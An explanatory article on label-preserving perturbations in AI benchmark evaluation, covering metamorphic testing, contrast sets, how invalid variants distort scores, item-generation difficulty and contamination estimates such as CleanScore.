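# Label-preserving perturbations: how test items are altered automatically, and how to check that the correct answer stays the same

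## Changing a test question without changing its answer

A label-preserving perturbation is an automatic change to a test question that leaves the correct answer as it was. People who evaluate artificial intelligence systems use such changes to find out whether a system's success rests on the substance of a question or on incidental features such as its spelling, its phrasing or the names in it. They take a question from a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions with known answers), let a program alter it, put both versions to the system and compare the results. Here is a question from primary-school arithmetic:

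> Anna has 12 coins. Ben has 4 fewer coins than Anna. How many coins does Ben have?

The answer is 8. A program might produce these four versions of it:

- Typo: Anna has 12 coins. Ben has 4 fewer conis than Anna. How many coins does Ben have?
- Synonym: Anna owns 12 coins. Ben owns 4 fewer coins than Anna. How many coins does Ben own?
- Paraphrase: Anna has 12 coins, 4 fewer than Ben. How many coins does Ben have?
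- Changed name: Maria has 12 coins. Ben has 4 fewer coins than Maria. How many coins does Ben have?

All four contain the same two numbers and nearly the same words, and one of them no longer has the answer 8.

An item is a question together with its reference answer. The item's label is the answer that counts as correct, which is 8 here. In other tests, the label may be a class such as "positive", or one of several options. A perturbation is the rule or program that alters an item, and a variant is the altered item it produces. An edit is label-preserving if the original label is still correct afterwards, and label-changing if a different label is now correct, whether or not anyone intended that.

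In the example above, the paraphrase changes the answer, because "Anna has 12 coins, 4 fewer than Ben" means that Ben has 16. The changed name also alters what the text says, since Maria and Anna are different people, but the answer stays the same. Preserving the meaning is therefore not the same as preserving the label, and which edits preserve the label depends on the task.

*It's the Decoding Format, Not the Perturbation* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, defines the condition formally. Maps t₁, …, t_M on images are label-preserving if, whenever a* is the correct answer to question q about image x, a* is also the correct answer to q about t_m(x), for every m. The study's maps include brightness changes, masks over the background and crops towards the region that matters for the question. The study describes these as label-preserving by construction, but this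 is true of a crop only if it keeps the evidence needed to answer the question, and a low-compute heuristic proposes where to crop.

Some edits will fail, so evaluators need to measure the validity rate, which is the share of variants for which the original label is still correct according to a stated check. The definition includes the check because two checks can disagree about the same variants. *INFACT* (2026), a benchmark of questions about videos, used a fairly strict check. For each type of edit, three annotators who had not seen the reference answers looked at 200 altered items, judged whether each was still answerable, and if so picked an answer. The majority vote gives the share of variants that remain answerable and the share of those answerable variants that keep the original label. Multiplying the two shares gives the validity rate. As a hypothetical example, if 96% of variants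 were answerable and 95% of those kept their label, the validity rate would be 91.2%.

### The saving, and its price

New test questions cost money because somebody has to work out the answers. A perturbation avoids this expense by altering an existing question and keeping its answer. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) built 677 pairs of original and altered questions from GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems, by changing characters' names in 341 cases and number formats in 336 ("60%" becomes "60 percent"). It counts a "flip" when a model f solves the original question q but not the variant q′, that is, when f(q) = a* and f(q′) ≠ a*. Both conditions use the same correct answer a*, so nobody has to solve q′. With a thousand questions, five perturbations and ten random versions of each, an evaluator gets fifty thousand variants without paying for new answers.

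The drawback is that the procedure doesn't detect edits that change the answer. The results then show a model that was right on the original and wrong on the variant, which is the same pattern a fragile model produces. *Fragile Reasoning* discarded pairs in which the edit had introduced ambiguity, but a variant can be unambiguous and still have a new answer, as the coin paraphrase does.

Reusing old items also copies their errors, because even a flawless label-preserving edit of a mislabeled item produces another mislabeled item. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used a statistical method to flag suspicious items, then inspected them by hand. It found that later datasets contained errors from GSM8K and from the answer key of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, sometimes across many generated variants.

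An edit can also fail to reach the model. *Auditing the Audit* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) reports this failure in its own perturbation audit. One perturbation was supposed to change how the answer options were labelled, but it wrote the change to a field that the scoring code did not read. As a result, the scored prompt was identical to the original in 100% of cases on two of the benchmarks, TruthfulQA and BBQ. A check against a different part of the code had put that share at 0.2% and 1.8%. Unchanged prompts make a model look perfectly steady. They also produce a perfect validity rate, because an unchanged question always keeps its answer, so a high rate means little unless the evaluator also confirms that the text changed.

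### Metamorphic relations

Software engineers used a version of this method long before language models existed. Testing a program requires a test oracle, a procedure that distinguishes correct behaviour from incorrect. Barr, Harman and colleagues explain in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* that a tester without an automatic oracle has to check outputs by hand, which is slow and expensive. Sometimes checking by hand is also infeasible. If a program reports the shortest route between two points in a large network, confirming the answer could mean comparing every possible route, and the number of routes grows exponentially with the size of the network.

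*Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) proposed a way to find bugs in a program without knowing the correct output. The tester derives a second input from the first, runs the program again, and checks the two outputs against each other. For example, in a network without one-way streets, the shortest distance from a to b must equal the shortest distance from b to a, so a program that returns two different distances has a bug.

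A rule of this sort is called a metamorphic relation. Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2018) give the standard definition, which is a necessary property of the target function over two or more inputs and their outputs, where "necessary" means that it follows logically from the algorithm. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) writes it as an implication, Rᵢ(x₁, x₂) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), f(x₂)), meaning that if the inputs stand in one relation, the outputs must stand in another. For the squaring function, x₂ = −x₁ implies f(x₁) = f(x₂), that is, x² = (−x)². A computer can reliably negate a number, and whether two outputs are equal is an objective question, so a violation means the program is faulty.

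Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, applied the idea to language software. Their invariance test applies a label-preserving perturbation and expects the same prediction. For example, replacing one place name with another in a tweet should not change the sentiment that a classifier assigns. Their directional test specifies how the prediction should or should not change. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet addressed to an airline should not make the predicted sentiment more positive. Neither test needs a labelled dataset, because both compare the predictions before and after the alteration. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, sees an economic advantage in this approach, because a relation has to be written only once and can then be used for millions of generated tests.

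For text, the obvious counterpart to x² = (−x)² is "a paraphrase keeps the answer", but this rule is much looser. Cho and colleagues call a relation of this kind more of a guideline, because it can be implemented in many ways and some produce faulty edits. For example, a perturbation meant to misspell a word in "What is the capital of Chile?" changed "capital" to "apitpul". Faulty edits were the most common source of false alarms in their experiments. The rule itself can also be false. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, a survey of 93 studies by Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), points out that small lexical, pragmatic or cultural differences between two paraphrases may legitimately call for different responses. It also describes a tension between relations that are too weak to catch failures and relations so strong that they raise false alarms.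 For the coin question, "any fluent rewording keeps the answer" is too strong, because a model that correctly answers 8 and then 16 would be marked wrong. "Any typo outside the numbers and comparison words keeps the answer" is much safer, but it doesn't test rewording.

Reusing the original label catches consistent wrong answers, which a metamorphic test misses. If a model wrongly answers 9 to both the original question and a valid variant, it passes the metamorphic test because its answers match, but it fails when they are compared with the label. The label doesn't help when the variant is invalid, meaning that its correct answer has changed. A model that answers both questions correctly then fails both checks, because its answer to the variant matches neither its first answer nor the old label.

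### Tools for comparing two texts

Fifty thousand variants are too many to read, so evaluators look for automatic ways to find the ones whose correct answer has changed. They often use text embeddings, entailment classifiers and LLM judges.

A text embedding model converts a text into a fixed-length list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors that lie close together. Cosine similarity measures this closeness as the cosine of the angle between two vectors, u·v / (|u||v|), which is 1 when they point the same way. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) cautions that what counts as "similar" depends entirely on what the model learned to do in training. Two questions can also have very similar vectors but different answers. For *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), annotators with mathematical training made small edits to 279 competition problems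 so that every answer changed. When the researchers used cosine similarity to search for the original of each edited problem, the correct one ranked first almost every time, even when the edit called for a new method of solution.

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) says that a premise entails a hypothesis if the hypothesis is true in every possible situation in which the premise is true. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example that "Two women are hugging each other" entails "Two women are showing affection". The reverse does not hold, so a check on a paraphrase has to test for entailment in both directions. An entailment classifier labels each pair of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neutral, and it should return "contradiction" for the two statements about who has fewer coins.

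An LLM judge is a large language model that assesses a text, typically against written criteria. Judges often grade another model's output, as *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) describes. To check a variant, the judge decides whether the new text still means or requires the same thing as the old. A judge that gives the same verdict each time may still be wrong. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found that judges whose repeated verdicts agree closely often have a severe bias towards options in a particular position.

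### What invalid variants do to a score

Suppose a model answers 90% of the original items correctly and harmless edits never affect its answers. An evaluator tests it on 1,000 variants, 50 of which now have a different correct answer without the evaluator noticing. The model gets 855 of the 950 valid variants right, or 90%. On the other 50, it answers the edited question, and the scoring program marks it wrong because its response doesn't match the old label. The evaluator reports a score of 85.5%, and the drop of 4.5 points is due entirely to the outdated labels.

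If a share q of the variants is invalid and the scorer marks all of them wrong, a robust model with true accuracy A appears to score (1 − q) × A, a false drop of q × A. Because the drop grows with A, the better model looks more fragile when the drop is measured in points. At q = 5%, a model with 50% accuracy loses 2.5 points and a model with 90% accuracy loses 4.5. The formula also gives the share of invalid variants that would explain a reported drop. For a model with 90% accuracy, about 2.2% invalid variants would be enough to produce a 2-point drop.

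Worst-case scoring rules magnify the problem. Suppose an item counts as solved only if the model gets all five of its variants right. If 5% of variants are invalid, at random, the chance that all five are valid is 0.95⁵, about 77%, and the robust 90% model appears to score about 70%. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) uses a related rule. It takes problems that a model always solves in their original form and measures how far accuracy drops on several families of rewrites, including rephrasings, new names, distracting additions and typos, all of which it treats as answer-preserving. Another family deliberately adds a contradictory premise, and there the correct response is that no solution exists. If accuracy drops by at least 0.25 in any family, the model's success on that problem counts as "spurious". A model that never errs would get this label if a quarter of a problem's rewrites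 in a single family had changed the correct answer.

All of this assumes that the edit affects the model's answer. A model that repeats its answer to the original question is marked correct if that answer matches the old label. Let r be the share of invalid variants on which a model produces the old label. The apparent score is then (1 − q) × A + q × r. If the edit never affects the model's answers, r equals A and the drop disappears. Assuming that the changed questions are as hard as the originals and that chance matches with the old label are negligible, the figures above give the following scores for the two kinds of model.

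| | Score against old labels | Score against corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| Model that responds to the edit | 85.5% | 90% |
| Model that ignores the edit | 90% | 85.5% |

The ranking is the wrong way round, and the evaluator has rewarded the very habit that the test was supposed to expose.

Models sometimes give the original answer to an edited problem. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) tests for this by slightly changing one number in a problem, since a model working from memory may still give the original answer. Huang and colleagues observed the behaviour in 2024 models. One of their problems is to find the probability that three people picked from ten at a round table sit in consecutive seats, which is 1/12. The edited version gives the three a speaking order and requires the first to sit next to the second and the second next to the third.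 Only two of the six possible orders place the middle person second, so the answer falls to 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got this wrong in half of 20 trials, and the researchers attributed 30% of the failures to reducing the new condition to the old one, as in a solution that ended at 1/12. They had written a new label for the edited problem. If a program had made the edit and kept the old label, 1/12 would have counted as correct.

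Wrong labels can therefore lower some models' scores more than others', and the difference can be large enough to reverse a finding. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) shows this for ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of difficult images. The images are not edited variants, but a wrong label affects the score in the same way. The study fitted a line to 67 conventionally trained classifiers, predicting their accuracy on the hard images from their accuracy on ordinary ones. It then compared 22 image–text models, which had no training on the benchmark's categories, with that line. On average, these models were 3.7 points below the line with the original labels and 2.1 points above it with corrected ones. The sign changed only in the average over the whole benchmark, though correction helped these models on both halves of it. The study suggests, but did not test, that the wrong labels may have most affected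 image–text models because the benchmark's makers had used one such model, CLIP, to screen the images.

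## Why the same edit keeps some labels and flips others

Changing "Paris" to "Rome" in a film review leaves the reviewer's verdict alone, but it changes the answer to a question about where the story takes place. To build this dependence on the task into the definition, let T be a task and y_T(x) the correct label of text x in that task. A perturbation p preserves the label of x when

y_T(p(x)) = y_T(x).

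The condition applies to each text separately, so the same perturbation may preserve one review's label and flip another's. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) also covers inputs that have no label. Its labelling function returns the symbol ⊥ for these inputs and one of the task's labels for all others. If a program cuts "4 fewer coins than Anna" from the coin question, the label changes from 8 to ⊥, because the question no longer has an answer.

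### Meaning and label come apart

An edit can keep the meaning and still change the label. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) includes preserving meaning among its constraints on such edits, but also gives the example of sorting passages into Modern and Early Modern English. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct answer. The same can happen whenever the label depends on the wording itself, as in judgements of grammar or style.

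Conversely, changing the hero's job in a hostile review alters what the review says but leaves it hostile, just as changing the name in the coin question leaves the answer the same. The catalogue of 191 metamorphic relations that Cho and colleagues drew from 44 papers lists a change of tense as keeping the output the same in sentiment analysis but changing it in question answering.

The table below shows five edits to one sentence: "The film is great, and a poodle wins the race in Paris." For entailment, the sentence is the premise and the hypothesis is "A poodle wins a race". For extractive question answering, where the answer is a stretch of the text, the question is "Where is the race?"

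| Edit | Two-way sentiment | Star rating | Entailment | Extractive question answering | Grammatical acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "great" → "superb" | Keeps: both words are praise | Doubtful: four stars may become five | Keeps: the hypothesis is only about the race | Keeps: same place | Keeps: either adjective fits |
| "great" → "not great" | Flips: praise becomes criticism | Flips: the rating falls | Keeps: the result of the race stands | Keeps: same place | Keeps: the negation is well formed |
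| "poodle" → "dog" | Keeps: plot detail | Keeps: plot detail | Flips: the dog may not be a poodle | Keeps: same place | Keeps: one singular noun for another |
| "Paris" → "Rome" | Keeps: plot detail | Keeps: plot detail | Keeps: the hypothesis names no place | Flips: the answer is now "Rome" | Keeps: one name for another |
| "wins" → "win" | Keeps: the praise is still clear | Keeps: the slip is the writer's, not the film's | Keeps: readers understand "wins" | Keeps: same place | Flips: the verb no longer agrees with "poodle" |

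Cho and colleagues note that replacing "great" with "superb" may raise a sentiment score, whereas "tallest" and "highest" are interchangeable in a question about buildings. The sentiment swap keeps the label when the only choices are positive and negative, because both words are clearly positive, but it may change the label on a five-star scale. If each star rating counts as either positive or negative, any edit that keeps the rating also keeps the sentiment, but an edit that keeps the sentiment may still change the rating, so fewer edits are safe with the finer labels.

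A column heading such as "question answering" is still too coarse, because the safe edits differ from question to question. In a passage about a race, inserting "almost" before "wins" doesn't change the answer to "Where is the race?", but it removes the answer to "Which animal wins?" *Semantics Altering Modifications for Evaluating Comprehension in Machine Reading* (2020) built a test from small insertions of this kind. The systems of that time had more trouble with adverbial changes, such as "almost", than with explicit negations, such as "didn't".

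### Entailment, step by step

"A poodle runs" entails "A dog runs", because every poodle is a dog. Suppose a program replaces a noun with the more general "animal".

1. In the hypothesis, the replacement gives "An animal runs". A running poodle guarantees that too, so the label is still entailment.
2. In the premise, it gives "An animal runs", and the hypothesis is still "A dog runs". The animal could be a horse, so the label becomes neutral.

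Entailments chain together. If P entails H, then P also entails anything that follows from H, and anything that entails P also entails H. An evaluator can therefore safely weaken the hypothesis or strengthen the premise. Generalising the noun in "A dog runs" weakens the sentence, so it is safe only in the hypothesis.

Negation reverses the pattern, because "No animal runs" is a stronger statement than "No dog runs". For example, the premise "No dog runs" entails the hypothesis "No poodle runs". Generalising the premise to "No animal runs" keeps the entailment label, but generalising the hypothesis that way instead changes it, since a horse may be running when no dog is.

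A position in a sentence is upward monotone if replacing the term there with a more general one always produces a sentence that follows from the original. It is downward monotone if the same is true for a more specific term. Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues (2019), in *Can neural networks understand monotonicity reasoning?*, show that one word can create both kinds of position. "Every" is downward in its first argument and upward in its second, so "Every person bought a movie ticket" entails "Every young person bought a ticket". "Exactly" allows neither replacement. Negation reverses the direction. "All" is downward in its first argument, but "not all" is upward there, so "Not all new workers joined for a dinner" entails "Not all workers joined for a dinner".

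A program that only looks for trigger words will therefore make mistakes. In *Selection Shapes the Boundary*, Choi (2026) ran one such program on Yanaka and colleagues' dataset, and it misclassified 542 of 5,382 hypotheses, about 10%.

The safe direction depends on the label as well as the grammar, so even a perfect grammatical analysis would not be enough to find it. "A poodle runs" contradicts "No dog runs", and the pair remains a contradiction if either sentence becomes stronger. Neutral pairs have no safe direction. For example, "A dog runs" is neutral toward "A poodle runs", but changing the hypothesis to "An animal runs" makes the pair an entailment.

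Readers can also disagree with a label that follows from logic. Yanaka and colleagues had crowd workers make part of a sentence more specific, which produced 15,339 sentence pairs. They derived each pair's label from monotonicity rules, then asked three workers to judge the pair. All three agreed with the derived label for only 3,354 pairs, or 21.9%. This figure understates the validity of the logic, since some rewrites were nonsense ("Tom doesn't live in yes") and workers could answer "unnatural". Even so, we can't assume that readers will agree with a derived label.

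### Edits that should change the answer

A model that answers "positive" to every review passes every invariance test, because if f(x) = c for all x, then f(p(x)) = f(x) for any edit p. Scoring against the original labels doesn't help much when most reviews are positive. On a set with 90% positive reviews, this model scores 90% before and after any label-preserving edit, so it looks perfectly robust. Only an edit that changes the correct answer will show that the model ignores its input.

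Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, proposed that the makers of a benchmark write such edits themselves. A contrast set is a group of slightly altered versions of one test item, typically with different correct labels. The makers first list the abilities the benchmark is meant to test, then sample items and make small changes that target those abilities, such as "shortest" to "longest", or "once she was picked" to "before she was picked" in a question about the order of events. They work without looking at a model's answers, so that the set doesn't merely reflect one model's weaknesses. An edit took one to three minutes for most of the ten datasets in the study, and fifteen minutes for grammatical parsing.

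The score is contrast consistency, the share of sets in which a model gets every item right, including the original. On Quoref, a reading test about which expressions refer to the same thing, a leading 2020 model scored 70.5 on the original items and 55.4 on the altered ones, with a consistency of 29.9%. The researchers' own scores fell from 95.2 to 88.4, so some of the model's 15-point drop may reflect harder or noisier items. On film reviews, the human scores differed by only 0.4 points between the original and altered items.

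Gardner and colleagues doubted that programs could alter items so that the correct label changes, because this usually requires a system that can already perform the task. Language models have since made such items easier to write. *Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets* (2025) used Gemini to produce 3,000 altered entailment items, and reviewers read a random 10% of them.

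Even people sometimes fail to change a label when they mean to. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) examined restaurant reviews that crowd workers had edited to change the sentiment about food or service. In a sample of 529 pairs, the majority of five other workers judged that 89 of the edits had failed. The sample deliberately included every known failure, so it overstates the failure rate. A filter based on two LLM judges rejected 84% of the failed edits, but also half of the successful ones.

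Pairs can also be designed so that a specific shortcut fails. Yadav and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?*, built 163 pairs of sentences in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, to test misogyny detectors. In 72 of the pairs, one sentence applies a slur to a woman and the other condemns the use of the same slur. A detector that flags every slur gets exactly half of these sentences right but no complete pair. The best of five simple classifiers labelled 93% of the sentences correctly, but got both sentences right in only 82% of the pairs. A frontier language model labelled every sentence correctly, so this set can now distinguish only between weaker systems.

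### Excessive invariance

*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) described image classifiers that were both too sensitive to irrelevant changes and too invariant to relevant ones. Tramèr and colleagues defined each fault. Suppose a classifier f labels x correctly, and x* is an altered version of x within some small distance ε.

- A sensitivity failure occurs when f(x*) ≠ f(x), on the assumption that the correct label is the same.
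- An invariance failure occurs when f(x*) = f(x) although a different label is now correct.

The two conflict when distance from the original is a poor guide to whether the label changes. The faulty coin paraphrase, "Anna has 12 coins, 4 fewer than Ben", is closer to the original wording than a long, chatty rewrite that keeps the answer at 8. Suppose developers train a model to give the same answer to every version within a certain distance of the original. If that distance is too short to reach the chatty rewrite, the model may still get it wrong. Any distance long enough to reach it also covers the faulty paraphrase, so the model learns to answer 8 when the correct answer is 16.

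Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a perfect measure of distance, which would remove the conflict, is as hard as solving the task. Under such a measure, a text would always be closer to examples with its own label than to examples with any other, so a program with one labelled example of each class could classify any text by finding the nearest example. A general similarity score used to check variants therefore cannot separate all label-preserving edits from all label-changing ones unless it amounts to a perfect solver. A score may still work well for a narrow family of edits.

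Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, found the trade-off in text. They trained BERT, an early language model, to keep its entailment judgements when words were replaced with synonyms. This cut the success rate of synonym attacks from 36% to 11%, but raised the success rate of antonym attacks, which aim to change the correct label without changing the model's answer, from 56% to 63%. Training on both kinds of edit brought the rates to about 26% and 34%, with no loss of ordinary accuracy. The rise in successful antonym attacks therefore came from training on synonyms alone, though the balanced model lost some of the protection against synonym attacks. The antonym figures assume that the swaps changed the correct labels, which is not always true. As the researchers point out, if a premise praises the weather and proposes going out to have fun, replacing "great" with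 "bad" still leaves "we should have some outdoor activities" entailed, because the proposal is still there.

Models from 2025 showed a similar fault in programming. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) gave six of them, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, altered versions of 50 LeetCode problems. One kind of edit reversed a pivotal word, such as "max" to "min". The researchers ran each program on the original problem's tests and counted a failure as a sign that the model had adapted to the edit. Only 54% of programs failed when the prompt kept the original function name. This measure can overstate adaptation, since a program can also fail because it is wrong for both versions. The test may also be unfair to the models, because a descriptive function name still refers to the old task and makes the prompt contradictory. With a neutral name, about 66% failed.

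*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) expands 100 school-level arithmetic problems into a suite of 4,473 tests. Some tests make harmless surface changes, while others no longer have a valid answer, so a model should refuse to answer or flag the problem. The stronger of its four models handled the harmless changes well.

### What translation and paraphrase should keep

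Translation and paraphrasing are usually done without a particular task in mind, so users expect them to keep many labels at once. Bianchi, Nozza and Hovy (2022), in *Language Invariant Properties in Natural Language Processing*, call such labels language-invariant properties, meaning that their values are the same before and after the transformation for every text in question. Their suggested list includes meaning, topic, sentiment, entailment and the demographic traits of the speaker.

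To test a property, they apply a classifier to the original and transformed texts and compare the predictions. Translation from Spanish into English preserved sentiment, but translation did not preserve the author's apparent gender. In a set of Italian reviews, 52% of which were written by men, one classifier attributed 56% of the originals to men but 64% of the English translations. For German, the share attributed to men rose from 49% to 61%. Paraphrasing English tweets sharply reduced the number that a classifier labeled hateful. One tweet lost that label because the paraphrase dropped the word "Savage" from a remark about Indians. Such an edit might preserve a tweet's topic label but change the hate-speech label that a benchmark needs.

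These results concern classifiers' predictions, not readers' impressions. The translation test also assumes that the classifiers are similarly biased in both languages. Comparing totals misses errors that cancel out. If ten positive texts become negative and ten negative texts become positive, the totals match even though twenty labels are wrong.

### Items whose label was never settled

All of this assumes that y_T has one correct value for each text. Many items may have no such value, which would leave an edit with nothing to preserve. This concern is partly justified for entailment data. In the development sets of SNLI and MultiNLI, two large collections of premise–hypothesis pairs, each item has five human labels. Figures in Choi imply that at least 15% of items in each set have a majority of only three votes to two.

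When only a bare majority of annotators supports a label, it is hard to tell whether an edit has flipped it. Suppose each annotator independently has a 60% chance of choosing "entailment" over "not entailment". Two separate panels of five reading the same text will reach different majorities about 43% of the time. If the chance is 95%, the panels will differ about 0.2% of the time. An evaluator who labels the original with one panel and the variant with another could blame the edit for a change caused by the choice of annotators. Searching for negation and similar operators won't identify the risky items, because Choi found almost no relation between such words and disagreement in the full development sets.

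Defining the task more clearly removes some disagreement. When Choi checked the trigger-word program by hand without written instructions, Choi and the program agreed on only 13.5% of items, because Choi was judging a different property. With a codebook, they agreed on 87.5% of a fresh sample of 200. Choi judged that about ten of the 25 disagreements in that sample depended on words such as "only" and "many", whose logical behaviour linguists dispute.

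For items like these, preservation is better treated as a matter of degree. An evaluator can compare the share of annotators who choose each label before and after the edit, and subtract half the sum of the absolute differences from 1. A split that moves from 60–40 to 45–55 scores 0.85, even though the majority label changes. One that moves from 95–5 to 60–40 keeps its majority label but scores only 0.65. When annotators are unanimous both before and after the edit, this measure matches the original definition. Vote shares can't replace a label that the task itself determines. The answer to the question about Ben's coins is still 8 even if two out of five annotators miscount them.

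## Same answer, different difficulty

A rewording can keep the answer to a question and still make the question harder. The coin question has this valid variant:

> If Ben found 4 more coins, he would have as many as Anna, who has 12. How many coins does Ben have?

Ben still has 8 coins, so the variant passes every check on the label. But "4 more" now requires subtraction, and a hasty solver will be tempted to add. If a model's accuracy drops on a thousand variants like this one, the labels can't be the cause, because they are all still correct. The drop may mean that the model is fragile, or just that the questions are harder.

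### Radicals and incidentals

Makers of school and admissions tests have long dealt with this problem. They write templates, known as item models, from which a computer generates many versions of a question, so that candidates can't share answers. The test is fair only if the versions are about equally hard.

The terms "radical" and "incidental" come from Sidney Irvine's chapter in *Item Generation for Test Development* (Irvine and Kyllonen, 2002). A radical is a feature that affects an item's difficulty, and an incidental is a surface feature that should not affect it. *Modeling Rule-Based Item Generation* (Geerlings, Glas and van der Linden, 2011) gives the example of a statistics question in which the need to apply Bayes' rule is a radical and the cover story is an incidental.

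They also turn the distinction into a formula. Leaving guessing aside, a person with ability θ solves an item of difficulty b with probability Φ(a(θ − b)), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve and a measures how sharply the item separates strong solvers from weak ones. For an item in family f, the difficulty is

b = Σᵣ d_fr βᵣ + ε, with ε drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ_f².

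Here βᵣ is the effect of radical r, d_fr is the number of times the family uses it, and ε is the variation that the incidentals cause. If a = 1, σ_f = 0.5 and the family's average difficulty equals the solver's ability, the solver has a 69% chance of answering correctly when an item is one standard deviation easier than average and a 31% chance when it is one standard deviation harder.

So incidentals can change the difficulty of individual items, as long as the changes average out to zero. An evaluator with a thousand variants can tolerate that noise. A shift in one direction is more damaging, and a program that rewrites every item in the same style can easily cause one. In that case the style is a radical, though the program's user believed it was an incidental.

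Supposedly incidental details may affect an item's difficulty even when the answer stays the same. In *A Feasibility Study of On-the-Fly Item Generation in Adaptive Testing*, Bejar, Lawless and colleagues (2003) built item models from 147 practice questions for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test. One question asks whether two cities 2,000 kilometres apart are more than 60 centimetres apart on a map where 1 centimetre represents 30 kilometres. The program can change the units, the scale and the distance between the cities, and it recalculates the 60-centimetre threshold so that the answer is always yes. The margin still varies, because one version compares 33.3 inches with 30, while another compares 133.3 centimetres with 130, which is harder to settle with a rough estimate. Even so, trial tests suggested that items from the same model behaved very similarly. In simulations where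 items from the same model behaved differently, scores remained unbiased but became less precise.

Young children's results depended more on surface features. *Establishing Cognitive Item Models for Fair and Theory-Grounded Automatic Item Generation* (Sonnleitner, Bernard and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 35,058 pupils, using 612 picture-based mathematics items generated from 48 item models for Luxembourg's school tests. Experts chose the pictured contexts expecting them to be incidentals. For number problems, changing the context significantly changed the difficulty in six of seven item models in Grade 1 and seven of eight in Grade 3, but only two of eight in Grade 5. These counts don't measure the size of the effects. The researchers found no clear rule for which contexts made items harder, so an evaluator can't reliably spot a harder variant by reading it.

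University students were less affected by changes to a question's parameters. *Effect of discrete and continuous parameter variation on difficulty* (Chen, Zilles and colleagues, 2019) examined more than 300 question generators from four science and engineering courses and found that, in most cases, the choice of parameters made no significant difference to difficulty. Test developers therefore have to measure whether a feature is incidental for each template and group of solvers. *Analysis of Data From an Admissions Test With Item Models* (Sinharay and Johnson, 2005) describes statistical diagnostics for doing so.

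### The form gap

Paraphrases can help show whether a model has memorised a benchmark, because a model that learned the published wording should lose accuracy when the wording changes. But harder wording also lowers accuracy. The form gap is the part of the difference in accuracy between originals and variants that does not come from having seen the originals.

This gap can be very large. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, reanalysed the answers of 47 public models and of 74 versions of Llama 2 that other researchers had fine-tuned under known conditions, often on the test questions themselves. On HellaSwag, which asks a model to choose the most plausible ending for a short scene, Llama 2 base models without this fine-tuning scored about 21 percentage points higher on the originals than on the paraphrases. This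 gap was as large as the one for models deliberately trained on the test. Xiao and Cheng attribute it to the benchmark's misleading wrong endings, which became harder for every model when paraphrased.

To correct for this, they subtract the base model's gap from the tested model's gap. After this correction, models trained on the original test questions averaged an advantage of 18.7 points on the published wording, while two control models trained only on the legitimate training questions showed −1.2 points. The correction assumes that the base model had not seen the test questions. HellaSwag had been public for about four years when Llama 2 came out, so some of the 21 points could reflect earlier exposure.

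Subtracting an average also does not remove differences between items. Xiao and Cheng flagged 152 of 1,000 HellaSwag items because their gaps were unusually large even for that benchmark, but only one of 659 GSM8K items.

### CleanScore

For most commercial models, nobody outside the company knows the training data, so an auditor may have no clean model to use as a baseline. *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) uses clean questions instead.

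They start with a published question and two fresh rewrites that keep its facts, numbers and answer. Let Y be 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. The difference for item i is

D_i = Y_iO − (Y_iF1 + Y_iF2) / 2,

where O is the public form and F1 and F2 are the fresh ones. A model that solves only the public form gets D_i = 1, and one that solves the public form and one rewrite gets ½. The average of D_i over the benchmark, Δ, has two parts:

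Δ = τ + b.

Here τ is the part of the observed gap due to exposure, and b is the form gap. Benchmark scores can't separate them, because either could account for all of a five-point gap.

To estimate b, the auditor writes a control bank of questions that have never been public. Each has a first version in the style of the benchmark and two rewrites made under the same rules as before. No model can have seen them, so their average gap, b_C, is purely a form gap. The control questions may still respond to rewriting differently from the benchmark's questions. The auditor therefore states a transport radius ρ, the largest difference between the two form gaps that the analysis allows:

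|b − b_C| ≤ ρ.

Suppose the data place Δ between L_Δ and U_Δ, and b_C between L_C and U_C. The form gap b is then at most U_C + ρ and at least L_C − ρ. Since τ = Δ − b, the exposure part lies between

L_Δ − U_C − ρ and U_Δ − L_C + ρ.

For example, Phi-3-mini scored 1.8 points higher on the public forms of 200 GSM8K questions and 0.8 points higher on the first versions of 60 control questions. With a radius of two points, the interval for τ runs from about −11 to +13 points. Nearly half of its width comes from uncertainty about the small control bank.

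The radius is a matter of judgement, and one that is too small can make the interval misleading. Opoku and Banahene simulated audits in which the two form gaps differed by five points. The interval contained the true value of τ only 44.5% of the time with a radius of zero, but almost always with a radius of five points.

They then audited five open models from 2024 on GSM8K and on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. None of the ten combinations of model and benchmark met their rule for reporting an advantage on public wording. But in simulations with a planted advantage of ten points, the rule flagged only 5% of GSM8K audits and 11% of ARC audits, so the results exclude only very large effects of exposure to the wording.

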